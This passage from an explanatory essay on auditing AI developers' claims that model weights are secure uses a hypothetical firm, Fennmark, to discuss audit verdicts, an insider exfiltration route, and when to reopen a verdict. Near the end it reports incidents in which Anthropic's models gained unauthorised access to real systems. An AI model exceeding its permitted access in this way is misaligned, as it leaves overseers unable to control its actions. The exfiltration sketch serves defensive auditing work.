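A company may be secure even if the verdict is "not supported," because a conclusion can be true even if the argument for it is inadequate. METR gave a similar verdict on Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

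Companies could misuse "not determinable" by withholding evidence that would hurt them. The auditor should reserve this verdict for honest gaps, such as logs the partner accidentally lost. An unjustified refusal to provide evidence should count against the claim and normally lead to "not supported". *Frontier AI Auditing* cites two financial auditing standards, ISA 705 and AS 3105, as precedents for drawing such conclusions.

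A verdict of "supported with stated exceptions" can also mislead if an exception removes most of the claim. The auditor could reasonably exclude the backup of a retired model in a vault they couldn't visit, because a reader who cares only about the current model can ignore it. Excluding the cloud partner would be unreasonable because the partner's copy is identical to Fennmark's own, so a theft there would do the same damage.

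The evidence from March does not support Fennmark's claim. At 6 p.m. on a Friday, an engineer could use the emergency account to open a compressed version of the weights and start sending it out just below the egress limit. If that version is 72 gigabytes, the transfer would finish at 10 a.m. on Saturday, before anyone reviews the account on Monday.

Together, the two weaknesses form a complete route to the weights, though neither looks alarming alone. The emergency account has a good purpose, and the egress limit worked as Fennmark had configured it. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that components that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination, and an auditor who listed these as two minor findings on different pages would have missed the route.

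Fennmark agreed before the fieldwork that a technician who could copy the weights alone and unnoticed would disprove its claim, and the same reasoning applies to an engineer. The company could object that the engineer would be identified from the log and that few people would risk prison. That makes an attempt less likely, but it doesn't change what Fennmark agreed would disprove the claim. Without that agreement, the two sides would have to argue about how honest Fennmark's engineers are, which no test can measure.

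Fennmark could repair this path within weeks by requiring a second engineer to approve emergency access and capping how much data each server may send in a week. Once the auditor confirmed both repairs, the verdict could change only to "not determinable", because nobody has tested whether the partner's technician could send the file slowly or carry a disk out. If the technician failed at both in a test, and the auditor had answered the other objections, the claim could be supported for the rest of 2028.

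Another auditor might draw the boundaries between these verdicts differently, because the field has no generally accepted criteria. Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked protocols for auditing AI companies seventh in importance among their priorities for AI security, and specifications for top-tier red-teaming second in cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells both audits and red-teaming, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could expand Irregular's market. Until auditing protocols exist, an auditor should publish the criteria along with the verdict.

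### Two opposite errors

An auditor can wrongly fail a company over an attacker that the company's security claim doesn't cover. Much of the criticism of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 concerned Chinese state hackers. Gupta reports that protecting against them would require major changes, such as isolating systems from outside networks and limiting staff access, which could slow the companies' work. The criticism may justify demanding more of the companies, but it isn't evidence about whether they can stop a criminal gang.

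This error can lead to overly strict security requirements, which Mitch and colleagues warn could limit innovation and keep small firms out of the market. It could also lead Fennmark to spend its budget on stopping an armed break-in while the emergency account stayed open. To avoid this, the auditor should be able to say which attacker in the claim could carry out each attack, and with what money, time and access. If nobody in OC3 could plausibly carry out an attack, the auditor should report it in a note to the board and leave it out of the verdict.

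An auditor can also make the mistake of passing a company on its paperwork alone. Fennmark has a written rule that two people must approve every reading of the weights, and thousands of records of these approvals. An auditor who checked only the rule and the records would have approved a system that one person could bypass. A good safeguard is to name, for each barrier in the assurance case, a test that the barrier could have failed. Without such a test, the auditor is relying on the company's claim that the barrier works.

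Passing a company whose weights could be stolen is usually worse for the public than failing a secure one, because a company can appeal an unfair verdict but can't recall stolen weights. But an auditor who worries mainly about being blamed for a theft may fail every company, and companies would then learn nothing from the verdict about what to fix. Publishing the reasoning for each attack path makes both errors easier for readers to spot.

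### When to reopen a verdict

A verdict describes Fennmark as it was when the auditor examined it. Even a recent report may be out of date. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) made this point about Anthropic's August report, which covered events only up to 15 July. He thought a one-month gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that a certificate should list the conditions it depends on and that a material change should automatically flag or downgrade it until somebody has reviewed the change. For slow-moving matters, such as how a company is run, it suggests a thorough review once or twice a year. Fennmark's verdict should expire with the claim on 31 December 2028, and these events should reopen it sooner:

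| Event | What the auditor examines again |
|---|---|
| A new cloud partner, or a new supplier at the existing one | The inventory, and every path through the new company's staff and systems |
| A breach at Fennmark, the partner or the auditor | What the intruder reached, and whether the audit relied on records the intruder could have changed |
| A jump in AI attack capability | The attacker profiles, and the steps at which staged attacks failed |
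| A change to the identity system, emergency access or egress limit | Every path that relies on it |
| A new main model | Where its copies are, how small a usable copy could be, and who might want it |
| A published way to defeat a safeguard, such as an encryption method | Every path that relies on it, and any encrypted copies already lost |

The assurance case saves work here because it shows which claims depend on the assumption that changed. A new cloud partner affects the claims about the inventory and the technician, but most of the evidence about Fennmark's own employees may still be valid.

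A developer's partners can introduce a weakness even when nothing changes at the developer. Three 2026 incidents in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems involved a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic later raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. An auditor has good reason to revise its own risk estimate when the company it is auditing does so after an incident.

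AI attack capability is the hardest trigger to define. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) concludes from cases between December 2025 and August 2026 that AI has removed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored operations and individuals. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) cites a Google report from May 2026 about criminals preparing to attack many targets through a previously unknown software flaw. Google had high confidence that the criminals had used AI to develop the attack. Both reports suggest that an attacker profile from 2024 would now be too weak, but neither identifies a date when an auditor should have withdrawn a verdict.

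If every new model reopened the verdict, Fennmark might never have a valid one. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns auditors against overreacting and notes that there is no consensus on how large a change in capability should count. Fennmark could choose to reopen the verdict only when a leading new model lets its testers complete a step of the staged attacks that they had failed before.

A broken encryption method would need a different response, because it could make encrypted copies stolen earlier readable. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency said that unspecified discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *英媒：Anthropic和OpenAI系统易受中国国家级黑客攻击*. The agency said the danger was not immediate and widespread, but warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data, hoping to read it later. If a thief took an encrypted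 backup from Fennmark in 2027, the company might reasonably have decided that no usable copy was lost. The auditor should still record the loss and reassess it if the encryption becomes breakable.

Someone also has to start the review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to oversee the company, can demand an outside audit of its risk reports but had not done so by August 2026, according to The Next Web. Fennmark's contract should therefore make the review automatic. The company would have to report any listed event to the auditor within a few days, and the public verdict would be marked "under review" until the auditor finished.
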